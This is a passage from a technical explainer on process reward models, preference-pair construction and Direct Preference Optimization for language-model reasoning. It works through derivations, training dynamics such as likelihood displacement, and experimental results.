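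Using more rollouts makes the soft estimate more accurate, but it pushes the hard label of almost any step towards 1. If a step has true value v, the chance that at least one of N rollouts succeeds, which makes the hard label 1, is 1 − (1 − v)ᴺ. For a poor step with a value of 0.1, that chance is 0.34 with 4 rollouts, 0.57 with 8, and over 0.99 with 64. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this when they marked 160 steps from GSM8K solutions by hand. Hard labels agreed with the human marks 86% of the time with 4 rollouts, and less often with more. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a statistical model of the success counts to argue that, among steps with a positive hard label, those with the fewest successes have the least reliable labels.

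The counts also give one way to judge which steps matter. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes a variant by Setlur and colleagues (2024), which scores a step by how much it changes the estimated value. The policy solved the pens problem in two of its eight original attempts, so the starting value is about 0.25. The division raises it by 0.35 and the multiplication by another 0.4, while the addition lowers it from 0.6 to zero. Supervised fine-tuning missed this distinction. But the unjustified "9 − 1 = 8" raises the value by 0.8, more than any sound step, because the right number is now written down.

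Rollouts are much cheaper than human labellers but use a lot of computation. If a ten-step solution is labelled with eight rollouts from each step, each rollout from step 1 adds nine more steps, each from step 2 adds eight, and so on, for a total of 360 steps. Labelling one solution therefore takes about as much computation as generating 36 solutions.

### Training a PRM on the counts

Jiao and colleagues run rollouts for only a sample of the questions, 10% in one logical reasoning dataset, and train a PRM to predict the counts. The PRM can then score new trajectories quickly. They also expect its scores to be less noisy than individual counts, since it learns from many similar steps.

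Their process reward model (PRM) is a classifier that predicts how many rollouts from a partial trajectory will succeed. It outputs a probability for each possible count, and training minimises −log p_r, where p_r is the probability given to the observed count r. They score a step by adding the probabilities of all counts of at least C, with C set to 2 for logical reasoning and 3 for mathematics.

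Suppose the PRM gives these probabilities for zero to five successes after the division step in the pens problem: 0.02, 0.08, 0.20, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.15. With C = 2, the step's score is 0.90. After the lucky solution's first subtraction, the probabilities might be 0.35, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, for a score of 0.35.

The threshold C is meant to stop a few accidental successes from making a bad step look good. On a question with four options, five random guesses include at least one right answer 76% of the time, but at least two only 37% of the time. Wang and colleagues instead trained their PRM on hard labels, which require only one success. Zhang and colleagues compared thresholds in mathematics, with eight rollouts per step, and found that performance fell as they required more successes. Guessing could justify a higher threshold in multiple-choice logic, but not the even higher one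 that Jiao and colleagues used for mathematics, so the two groups disagree.

### Combining step scores into one

A preference between trajectories requires a single score for each. Jiao and colleagues multiply:

r_p(τ) = Πₜ P(at least C successes from step t)

In the logic problems, each step has an action, such as choosing which conditions to combine, and an observation stating what follows. The action and the observation each contribute a separate factor.

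Multiplying step scores penalises long solutions because each score is below one. If every step scores 0.95, a 5-step solution gets 0.77, a 20-step solution 0.36 and a 40-step solution 0.13. Jiao and colleagues saw scores fall with length and considered this useful because it discourages padding, but it would also penalise a solution that carefully checks its own result. Wang and colleagues use the lowest step score instead, which avoids the steady decline. Lightman and colleagues compared the two methods using their human-labelled PRM and found little difference, with 78.2% for the product and 77.6% for the minimum.

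A more basic objection to multiplying rollout scores is that each step's value already includes everything that may happen later. If a policy has an even chance of eventual success at each of five points, its overall chance is still even, but multiplying the five values gives about 0.03. A PRM trained on human marks instead estimates whether each step is correct. If each estimate takes the earlier steps as correct, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Jiao and colleagues' product of rollout scores should therefore be read as a ranking score, not a probability.

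Zhang and colleagues make this objection and recommend using only the last step's score when a PRM has learned from rollouts. In their tests, the last score was better than the product or the minimum at picking solutions with correct answers. But it can't distinguish between two solutions that both reach the correct answer. In the pens problem, the sound and lucky solutions both end on 8, so both have a final step value of 1. The product of the raw values includes the earlier steps, and it is 0.6 for the sound solution and 0.2 for the lucky one.

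### What is wrong with rollout labels

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained a PRM on rollout labels and were disappointed with the result. They then used two tests to compare PRMs trained on four sets of labels. In ProcessBench, the PRM must find the first wrong step in a solution or judge that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on error-free ones. In the other test, the PRM picks one of eight solutions and gets credit if the answer is right.

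| Source of step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts (Zhang and colleagues' data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human labellers (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were the best for finding errors, even though they made up the smallest dataset. For picking answers, the order of the last three rows reverses, but they are only a point apart, and a simple majority vote beat them all with 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the lucky solutions. A PRM that spots the bad reasoning in these solutions marks them down, so it does worse at picking answers than a PRM that overlooks it. This probably also explains why Wang and colleagues found their rollout labels better than PRM800K, since they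 measured success by the answers picked.

The weakness is greatest on hard problems. On GSM8K, the PRM trained on Zhang and colleagues' rollouts was the best of the four at finding errors. On olympiad problems, it accepted only 41% of fully correct solutions, compared with 87% for the PRM trained on human labels. This is probably because the policy often fails on hard problems even after a correct step, so correct steps get negative labels.

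*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels produced with seven Qwen models with human marks from PRM800K. Agreement ranged from 61% to 67%, far below the 86% in the Math-Shepherd check, which used a small sample of easier problems. Using a larger model did not help. Labels from a general 32-billion-parameter model matched the human marks 63% of the time, and those from a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model matched 66% of the time.

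One cause is that a capable model can recover from a mistake. In the pens table, two of the five rollouts from "each pen costs 2" succeed, but only by correcting the price later. The false step then gets credit for the correction. Xie and colleagues had a language model check each successful rollout for this kind of correction, and if it found one, they counted the rollout as a failure for that step. They then trained a PRM, replaced any label that differed too much from the PRM's score, and trained again, three times in all.

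Judge-based correction raised the PRM's average F1 on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 44.3, and relabelling raised it to 57.4. In one example, a PRM trained on the raw labels gave 89 out of 100 to a step that treats 481 (13 × 37) as prime, while the final PRM gave it 36. Relabelling assumes that when the PRM disagrees with a label, the PRM is usually right. Xie and colleagues consider that reasonable only because the judge has already removed many of the errors.

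### Judges, proof checkers and stronger models

A language model can also mark the steps directly, as the judge did in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. This takes one reading of the solution instead of dozens of rollouts and needs no known answer, but the labels contain the judge's errors. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which supplied the labels, located the error in only 39% of faulty olympiad solutions but correctly accepted 93% of sound ones, so it was mostly too lenient. Its F1 on ProcessBench was 61.2, compared with 87.9 for OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model. The quality of the labels therefore depends heavily on the choice of judge.

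Rollouts and judges tend to fail for different reasons, so Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if both methods put the first error in the same place, which left about 40% of their data. A PRM trained on this subset found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the rollout labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey from August, reports that automatic step labels can still be worse than those from people or model judges, and that this kind of filtering helps.

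Other groups avoid both rollouts and judges. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) uses the programs Z3 and Isabelle to check each step of problems in formal logic and theorem proving. These labels are accurate but exist only for problems written in a formal language. The PRMs trained on them still improved on ordinary written reasoning. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* replaces repeated rollouts with a score from information theory, and its PRMs did better on step-level tests than PRMs trained on rollout labels.

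The easiest way to label preferences is to assume that a stronger model's solution is better than a weaker one's. Trainers generate one solution with each model and label the stronger model's as chosen, without checking either. This fails when the stronger model is wrong, as the teacher often was on the hard problems in s1, or when the weaker model is right. If the policy happened to write the sound solution to the pens problem, trainers would label it as rejected and choose the stronger model's version of the same reasoning. The label would then mostly reflect which model wrote the text, and a policy can learn that bias.

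### Why step values go stale

A judge or human labeller assesses whether a step is correct. Correctness does not depend on the policy that continues the solution, so dividing 12 by 3 to find the number of packs is right whatever follows. A step value, usually written V^π(s), does depend on the policy, because it is the chance that a particular policy π will reach the answer from a partial trajectory s. After the division, a weak policy might succeed 60% of the time and a strong one 99% of the time.

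Training changes the policy, so the stored values gradually become out of date. This does little harm if the current values all rise together, because the ranking stays the same, but it matters if they change unevenly. For example, if the policy learns to check its assumptions, the value of "each pen costs 2" might rise from 0.4 to 0.9 while that of the division rises from 0.6 to 0.95. The gap would shrink from 0.2 to 0.05, although the step about the pens is still wrong and the division still right. Values borrowed from another model have the same problem from the start.

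The PRM may also have to score solutions unlike those it was trained on. Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B by reinforcement learning with their PRM's scores as the reward. Before this training, picking solutions with the PRM gave 37.3% accuracy on MATH, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After it, the PRM gave 41.1% and the vote 42.3%. They suspect that the PRM was no longer good enough for the improved policy. The evidence is modest, since the final gap is about six problems out of 500 and the PRM still did better than the vote on GSM8K.

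Trainers can run new rollouts and retrain the PRM after each round, but they then have to label the new rollouts each time. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes an alternative called PRIME, which derives step rewards from outcome labels alone and keeps updating the reward model on the policy's latest trajectories.

### From scores to preference pairs

Jiao and colleagues build preference pairs with two rules. Under the first, the chosen trajectory can be any that passes the outcome check, and the rejected one any that fails on the same problem. If r of eight trajectories pass, there are r(8 − r) possible pairs, which is 7 when one passes, 16 when four pass, and 0 when all pass or all fail.

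The pens problem has two passes and six failures, which make 12 pairs. The sound solution is chosen in six of them and the lucky solution in the other six. In one of those last six, the rule ranks the lucky solution above the rounding one, although the rounding one used the better method. Training on that pair therefore teaches the policy to favor the worse reasoning.

The second rule matches right against right. It takes two trajectories that both pass and makes a pair if their scores differ by more than a margin, σ:

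r_p(τ_a) − r_p(τ_b) > σ

The higher-scoring trajectory, τ_a, is chosen. In the invented PRM scores from earlier, the first step gets 0.90 in the sound solution and 0.35 in the lucky one. If their final steps get 0.98 and 0.90, the products are 0.88 and 0.32. The gap of about 0.57 exceeds a margin of 0.5, so the rule adds a thirteenth pair, with the sound solution chosen and the lucky one rejected. With a margin of 0.7, the rule would not add this pair.

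Using the raw counts from five rollouts would be riskier. The products were 0.6 and 0.2, but the standard error of that 0.4 gap is about 0.28, so the difference could well be due to chance.

A smaller margin gives more pairs but makes them less reliable. On the logical reasoning dataset LogiQA-v2, Jiao and colleagues had 133,458 right-against-wrong pairs. A margin of 0.7 added 14,678 right-against-right pairs, 0.5 added 27,682, and 0.3 added 46,318. They chose 0.5 for that dataset because the pairs from the 0.3 margin made the trained model worse than using no right-against-right pairs.

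The second rule can also use problems that the first cannot. If all eight trajectories pass, the first rule has no wrong answer to reject, but the second has 28 possible pairs, some of which may differ enough in score. Neither rule pairs two wrong trajectories, so the pairs don't show that the rounding solution is better than the tripling one. A step score could rank them, but the policy would then learn to prefer a solution with the wrong answer.

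Jiao and colleagues use the score gap only to decide whether to make a pair, so a trajectory that nearly succeeds gets the same label in the dataset as one that fails badly.

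## How does a preference between two trajectories change the model?

A preference pair records which of two solutions is better, but not how much the language model's probabilities should change. Developers used to work that out by training a reward model on the pairs, then using reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reduced these two stages to one by training the language model directly on the pairs.

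After copying Qwen3 32B's solutions no longer helped Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues still got a useful training signal from those solutions by pairing each with a worse one.

### From a reward to a loss

Suppose every trajectory τ for a problem x has a reward r(x, τ). Trainers want a policy π that earns a high average reward but stays close to the reference model π_ref, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning:

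maximise E_π[ r(x, τ) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The number β sets the penalty for each unit of drift. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty: a learned reward is accurate only for text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy may put all its probability on a single high-scoring answer.

The KL divergence is the average of log π(τ | x)/π_ref(τ | x) over the policy's own trajectories. Dividing the objective by −β therefore gives a quantity to minimise:

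E_π[ log π(τ | x)/π_ref(τ | x) − r(x, τ)/β ]

Now define a new distribution, which reweights the reference model by the reward:

π*(τ | x) = π_ref(τ | x) · exp(r(x, τ)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(τ | x) · exp(r(x, τ)/β) over all trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to minimise then equals KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The policy doesn't affect Z(x), and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are the same, so π* is the best policy.

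In the pens problem, the reference model succeeds about a quarter of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the best policy succeeds 48% of the time when β = 1 and 99.99% of the time when β = 0.1. The probability of every passing trajectory rises by the same factor, so the ratio of the lucky solution's probability to the sound one's doesn't change. As β approaches zero, π* approaches the reference model restricted to passing trajectories, which is the distribution q that expectation-maximisation produced for self-training.

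Nobody can compute π* directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every solution the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues solve the equation for the reward instead:

r(x, τ) = β log π*(τ | x)/π_ref(τ | x) + β log Z(x)

A trajectory's reward is now the log of the ratio of its probability under the best policy to its probability under the reference model, plus a term that is the same for every trajectory on that problem.

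The Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of choice, connects rewards to preferences. If τ_w is the chosen trajectory (the winner) and τ_l the rejected one (the loser), then

P(τ_w preferred to τ_l) = σ( r(x, τ_w) − r(x, τ_l) ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here σ is the logistic function, not the score margin used for building pairs. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) derive this formula in their tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* by assuming that a judge perceives each reward with some random error.

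Only the difference between the rewards matters, so the two Z(x) terms cancel. Putting the trainable policy π_θ in place of π* and maximising the probability of the observed labels gives the DPO loss:

L_DPO(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log π_θ(τ_w | x)/π_ref(τ_w | x) − β log π_θ(τ_l | x)/π_ref(τ_l | x) ) ]

This is an ordinary classification loss, like one for predicting which of two trajectories is labelled "chosen". It needs no reward model, only four log-probabilities per pair, and the two from the reference model never change. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) computed the reference log-probabilities once, before the first update, so it did not need to keep the reference model in memory. Jiao and colleagues apply the loss to their right-against-wrong and right-against-right pairs together.

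The derivation does not guarantee that training ends at π*. Suppose a problem has three possible answers, A, B and C, and every pair compares A with B. The loss then depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. If that ratio is 5 to 1, a policy that gives A 5%, B 1% and C 94% has the same loss as one that never gives C. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) uses this argument to prove that, for a close relative of DPO, a policy with the lowest possible loss can be arbitrarily far from the reference model. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO's target distribution differs from π*.

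### What one update does

Write r̂(τ) for β log π_θ(τ | x)/π_ref(τ | x), the reward implied by the current policy. The gradient of the loss is

∇L_DPO = −β E[ σ( r̂(τ_l) − r̂(τ_w) ) · ( ∇log π_θ(τ_w | x) − ∇log π_θ(τ_l | x) ) ]

Training moves the model's parameters against this gradient. The first term in the last bracket makes the chosen trajectory more likely, and the second makes the rejected one less likely. Supervised fine-tuning has only the first term.

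The factor σ( r̂(τ_l) − r̂(τ_w) ) sets how much each pair counts. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both implied rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight falls below 0.05 when the chosen trajectory's implied reward is 3 higher than the rejected one's, and rises to 0.95 when it is 3 lower. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

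β appears twice. It multiplies the whole gradient, and it also determines how far the probabilities must move before a pair stops counting. A lead of 3 requires the log-ratios to differ by 30 when β is 0.1, but only by 6 when β is 0.5.

The loss weights every token of a trajectory equally, so it does not single out the step where the rejected solution went wrong.

### How the chosen trajectory can become less likely

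Here is what the loss does for one pair, with β = 0.1.

| | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Difference in implied reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −50 | −48 | 0 | 0.693 |
| After training | −52 | −60 | 1 | 0.313 |
| Another possible result | −45 | −53 | 1 | 0.313 |

The loss starts at ln 2, or 0.693. In the second row, the chosen log-probability has changed by −2 and the rejected one by −12. Multiplying the difference of 10 by β gives 1, so the loss is −log σ(1), or 0.313. The loss has more than halved, although the chosen trajectory is now about a seventh as likely as it was at the start. In the last row, the chosen trajectory is 148 times as likely as it was at the start, and the loss is also 0.313.

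Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the result in the second row likelihood displacement, meaning that the log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the loss. The pattern is common. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a small experiment with GPT-2 Medium and 100 pairs of chat responses, in which the average chosen log-probability fell from −247.2 to −308.3 between epochs 1 and 1,000, and the rejected one from −258.9 to −436.9. On reasoning data, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, found that plain DPO lowered the probability of the chosen solutions to GSM8K problems.

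Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the lost probability goes to responses as good as the chosen one, such as a reworded version of the sound solution. To see where it goes, they trained models on single prompts with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose. In a larger test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests. Both responses were refusals in most of those pairs, and the model's refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

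### Why similar trajectories are the most at risk

The cause is that one set of parameters produces both trajectories. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. A small DPO update changes the chosen log-probability by an amount proportional to

‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l

The first term comes from raising the probability of the chosen trajectory, and the second is a side effect of lowering the probability of the rejected one. If the trajectories have little in common, the second term is near zero and the chosen trajectory becomes more likely. If their gradients point the same way and the rejected trajectory's gradient, g_l, is larger, the chosen trajectory becomes less likely.

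The sound and adding solutions to the pens problem both open with "12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs". These are the same tokens in the same context, so their terms cancel exactly. After the first difference, the wording may still be much alike ("so the pens cost …"), but the contexts differ. Training raises the probability of such phrases in the chosen solution and lowers it in the rejected one, and the two effects nearly cancel. If the downward push is stronger, for instance because the rejected text is longer, the small remainder lowers the probability of the chosen solution.

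Small average changes in token log-probability add up over a long trajectory. If log-probability falls by an average of 0.001 per token over 10,000 tokens, the trajectory's total log-probability falls by 10, which makes the trajectory about 22,000 times less likely.

Razin and colleagues turn this idea into a measure of similarity that takes one pass over the data to compute. They add up the network's internal vectors at every position of the chosen response to get H_w, do the same for the rejected one to get H_l, and compute H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖². They trained three models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores from the chat dataset UltraFeedback. The higher the score, the more probability the chosen responses lost, though they gained probability when scores were low. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often the longer one.

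Pal and colleagues (2024) had suggested a simpler predictor of displacement, a small edit distance, meaning that few changes turn one text into the other. In Razin and colleagues' tests, edit distance did not predict displacement. It could still do so in mathematics, where two solutions can easily differ by a single symbol, as two chat responses rarely do.

Some researchers argue that displacement is unavoidable, but Razin and colleagues' low-scoring pairs show that chosen trajectories can gain probability. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises one argument for unavoidable displacement. Averaged over trajectories drawn from the reference model, log π_θ/π_ref equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which is never positive, so the average trajectory must lose probability. However, the chosen trajectories are selected from the reference model's output rather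 than drawn at random. The argument is strongest when the trainers have already fine-tuned the reference model on the chosen trajectories, since its output then resembles them. That fits Pang and colleagues' observation that the fall was steeper after such fine-tuning.

### Where the probability goes

Recent work on the dynamics of DPO concentrates on the part of the gradient that makes the rejected trajectory less likely. Suppose that at some point in a rejected trajectory, the model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the trajectory contains the third. An update of size 1 from this part of the gradient, applied directly to the raw scores behind the probabilities, changes the probabilities to 0.959, 0.038 and 0.003. The second token loses about half its probability even though nobody labelled it as bad, and the most likely token gains. Researchers call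 this the squeezing effect.

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, trace the effect to the shape of the loss, because downward pushes make errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply. Their method counters this by computing each update with the parameters of the network's last layer slightly shifted. In tests with GPT-2 and the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, the shift raised the probability of chosen responses and stopped the model's most confident response from gaining probability.

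*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, reports that squeezing is worst when the rejected response is already unlikely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes a related pattern in a small language model, where DPO disproportionately suppresses low-probability responses. For reasoning data, this is a reason to choose rejected responses from mistakes the policy makes. Lowering the probability of an absurd solution that the policy would never write teaches it little and may disturb the probabilities of other responses.

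The rejected half of each pair is still useful. Pang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions alone also raised the probability of incorrect ones, almost to the same level, because the two are similar as text. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the effects of the two halves during training and finds that the chosen half contributes most early on, while the rejected half contributes more later on responses unlike the training data. This may help explain why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

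### Keeping the chosen trajectory likely

The most common remedy adds a supervised term to the loss. Pang and colleagues use

L = L_DPO − α · log π_θ(τ_w | x) / |τ_w|

where |τ_w| is the number of tokens in the chosen trajectory and α is 1. After one round of training on the same pairs, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 73.1% on GSM8K with the extra term and 61.8% without it, and the chosen solutions gained probability instead of losing it.

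In the earlier example, if the chosen trajectory has 100 tokens, DPO initially raises its probability with a weight of 0.05, and the extra term adds 0.01. When the loss has fallen to 0.313, DPO's weight is down to 0.027 for both the chosen and rejected trajectories, but the extra term still adds 0.01. For a 10,000-token trajectory it would add only 0.0001, so training on long solutions may require a larger α.

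*GroupDPO* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with and without this supervised term, using a variant of DPO on groups of eight responses. Without the term, the model scored 74.2% on 500 MATH problems after 200 steps and 0% after 1,139. With it, the model scored 87.4% after 500 steps and 85.8% at the end of training.

Adding a supervised term to DPO works less well on chat data. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), DPO with this term scored below plain DPO in eight of nine comparisons across three models. One possible reason is that a chosen solution to a mathematics problem has passed a check, while a chosen chat response is only the better of two and may not be worth copying. Razin and colleagues found that the supervised term prevented the drop in refusals, but that training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores worked better.

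Length normalisation addresses DPO's sensitivity to trajectory length. DPO sums over tokens, so lowering each token's log-probability by 0.01 widens the gap by 10 if the rejected trajectory has 1,000 tokens, but by only 1 if it has 100. The longer trajectory therefore has more influence on the loss, whatever its quality. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that models trained with DPO exploited length on two standard datasets of human preferences. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that a correction made responses 10–40% shorter and improved their quality.

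*Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* describes the version used for the OLMo models, which divides each log-ratio by the length of its response and sets β to 5 instead of the 0.1 in the example. If both trajectories in the example had 100 tokens, the loss would fall from 0.693 to 0.474. The loss would fall even though the chosen trajectory became less likely, so dividing by length reduces length bias but does not rule out displacement. It also does not remove length bias in the labels, such as the bias Jiao and colleagues introduce by multiplying step scores.

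Trainers can also stop early. *ACPO* (2026) tracked a model for images and text during DPO and found that the implied reward of the chosen responses rose briefly, then fell markedly after about 1,000 steps. Further training is unlikely to reverse the fall. In the experiments of *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three. The same paper proposes a loss that pulls a chosen response's probability back towards its reference value more strongly the further it falls.

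The training loss keeps improving throughout training, so trainers can't use it to decide when to stop. They have to watch the log-probabilities of the chosen trajectories and the accuracy on held-out problems. Pang and colleagues used 1,000 held-out problems to choose their stopping point.

### Comparing one step at a time

A different way to reduce the side effects is to compare less text. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, argue that whole-trajectory pairs suit long solutions badly, because most wrong solutions start well and go wrong partway through. Their loss keeps the form of DPO but compares only the next step after a shared, correct opening s₁, …, sₖ₋₁:

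L_step(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log π_θ(s_w | x, s₁…sₖ₋₁)/π_ref(s_w | x, s₁…sₖ₋₁) − β log π_θ(s_l | x, s₁…sₖ₋₁)/π_ref(s_l | x, s₁…sₖ₋₁) ) ]

Each pair starts from a solution with a wrong answer. A person or GPT-4 finds the first incorrect step, which becomes s_l. The model then generates several continuations from the last correct step, and a correct next step from one of them becomes s_w. For the pens problem, the opening would be "12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs", the chosen step "4 × 2 = 8" and the rejected step "4 + 2 = 6".

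In this case, using a step pair instead of a whole-trajectory pair changes little, because both solutions open with identical text, which cancels in the loss. The choice matters more when the wrong solution words its correct opening differently, such as "3 pens to a pack, so 4 packs". A whole-trajectory pair then makes that valid step less likely, along with everything after the error, including correct arithmetic on a wrong number. If a 20-step solution goes wrong at step 12 and shares no wording with the chosen one, whole-trajectory DPO lowers the probability of all 20 steps, including the 11 correct ones before the mistake, while the step-level loss lowers only that of the mistake.

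*GPO* (2025) gives this narrower credit a precise form. A step's advantage is how much it raises the expected result above the average from that point. If the preferences follow these advantages, the best policy is the same as under a form of imitation that weights each step in proportion to exp(advantage/β). In the last section's invented rollout counts, the multiplication has an advantage of 0.4 and the addition has one of −0.6, so at β = 0.1 their weights are about 55 and 0.002.

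This approach requires someone to find the error. Some groups use step values from a tree search or scores from a PRM, as *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes, but those labels have the faults already discussed. *Step-Controlled DPO* avoids having to find errors by generating solutions that start to go wrong at a step the trainers have picked. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) argues that correcting only the first mistake ignores the other steps, and uses PRM scores for all of them. The next section covers how much these methods improve accuracy.

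### Losses for other kinds of labels

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a judge sometimes prefers the worse option, but an outcome check never ranks a wrong answer above a right one. The DPO loss on such pairs can always be reduced by widening the gap. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) sets a target for the gap instead. In the form given by *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the loss is the squared distance between β times the difference in log-ratios and ½. With β = 0.1, the target difference is 5, so IPO would reduce the difference of 10 in the example pair. The target does not prevent displacement, which Razin and colleagues also observed with IPO. Jiao and colleagues' model did worse with IPO than with DPO, scoring 44.5% on LogiQA-v2 compared with 53.1%.

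*SimPO* (2024) removes the reference model and sets the reward to β times the average log-probability per token, which makes the rewards of long and short solutions comparable. *MDPO* (2025), which applies SimPO to mathematics, explains that the chosen trajectory's reward should exceed the rejected one's by a fixed margin. From the first update, SimPO also gives less weight to pairs that the policy already ranks correctly, whereas DPO weights all pairs equally at the start.

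Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), introduced in *KTO* (2024), trains on individual trajectories labelled desirable or undesirable, rather than on pairs. An outcome check provides these labels. KTO can use more problems than paired methods because it can train on failures even when a problem has no correct trajectory to pair with them. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the loss, which compares a trajectory's log-ratio with a baseline, the policy's overall divergence from the reference model.

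Training with any of these losses can be repeated in rounds, with the newly trained policy generating the next set of trajectories. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that this loop can become unstable under both IPO and DPO if the updates are too aggressive and most of the data comes from the current policy. The policy can oscillate when preferences are circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. When preferences form a consistent order, such as right answers over wrong ones, the policy can collapse onto a few responses, which leaves later rounds with little variety to compare.

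## Does training on simulated and ranked trajectories improve reasoning?

The training should be judged by whether the model solves more new problems than before, and more than a model trained only to copy correct solutions. A falling training loss isn't enough evidence of better reasoning, because the loss can fall while correct solutions become less likely. Jiao and colleagues ran one of the clearest experiments on this, using offline simulation during training instead of searching when the model is asked a question.

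### An experiment in logical reasoning

The experiments mainly used Llama-2-7B-chat, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, and LogiQA-v2, a multiple-choice test of logical reasoning with 12,567 training questions and 1,572 test questions. The prompt was a worked example in which a college decides which of six teachers to send abroad under four conditions. The solution applies the conditions one at a time.

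Jiao and colleagues first fine-tuned the small model on solutions written by a larger one, Llama-2-70B-chat. The small model then wrote ten solutions to each training question, and on average six reached the right answer. They scored these solutions with a PRM trained on rollout counts, built their two kinds of preference pair, and applied DPO. For a second round, they had the improved model write new solutions and trained it again.

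The second round also included two reinforcement learning methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an extra network, the critic, to predict the reward, and compares each attempt's reward with that prediction. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares each attempt's reward with the average for other attempts at the same question. Both used the PRM's scores as well as the outcome check.

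| Training on LogiQA-v2 | LogiQA-v2 | ReClor |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the larger model's solutions | 45.5% | 53.4% |
| SFT with the model's own correct solutions added (best version) | 48.1% | 53.0% |
| ReST-EM, first round | 49.4% | 51.5% |
| DPO, right-against-wrong pairs | 53.1% | 60.4% |
| DPO, with PRM-ranked pairs added | 55.5% | 61.7% |
| Second round, DPO on right-against-wrong pairs | 56.7% | 61.0% |
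| Second round, DPO with PRM-ranked pairs | 57.3% | 61.8% |
| Second round, PPO | 56.2% | 61.2% |
| Second round, GRPO | 57.3% | 61.7% |

ReClor is a different logic test, so its column shows how well the training carried over to questions from another source.

Training with DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions raised accuracy on LogiQA-v2 by 7.6 points. Imitating the model's own correct solutions gained at most 3.9 points, and ReST-EM got worse in its second round. The incorrect solutions, which imitation discards, evidently helped. The DPO runs took under 16 hours on four H100 GPUs, while PPO and GRPO took more than 40. GRPO only matched the best DPO result, though Jiao and colleagues ran each reinforcement learning method just once.

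The evidence for the PRM-ranked pairs is weaker. With 1,572 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a gain of 2.4 could be partly chance. Averaging three training runs, as Jiao and colleagues did for DPO, does not remove that uncertainty, because all three were tested on the same questions. Their score for DPO without these pairs also varies between experiments, from 53.1% to 54.4%. The higher figure comes from their comparison of score margins, where adding ranked pairs gave 50.4% with a margin of 0.3, 55.5% with 0.5 and 54.3% with 0.7. The pairs therefore helped at only one of the three margins. In the second round, the pairs added only 0.6 points.

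Training with PRM-ranked pairs may still require fewer answer keys. With answers for only 40% of the questions, it reached 53.5%, close to the 53.9% that DPO reached in the same experiment with all the answers.

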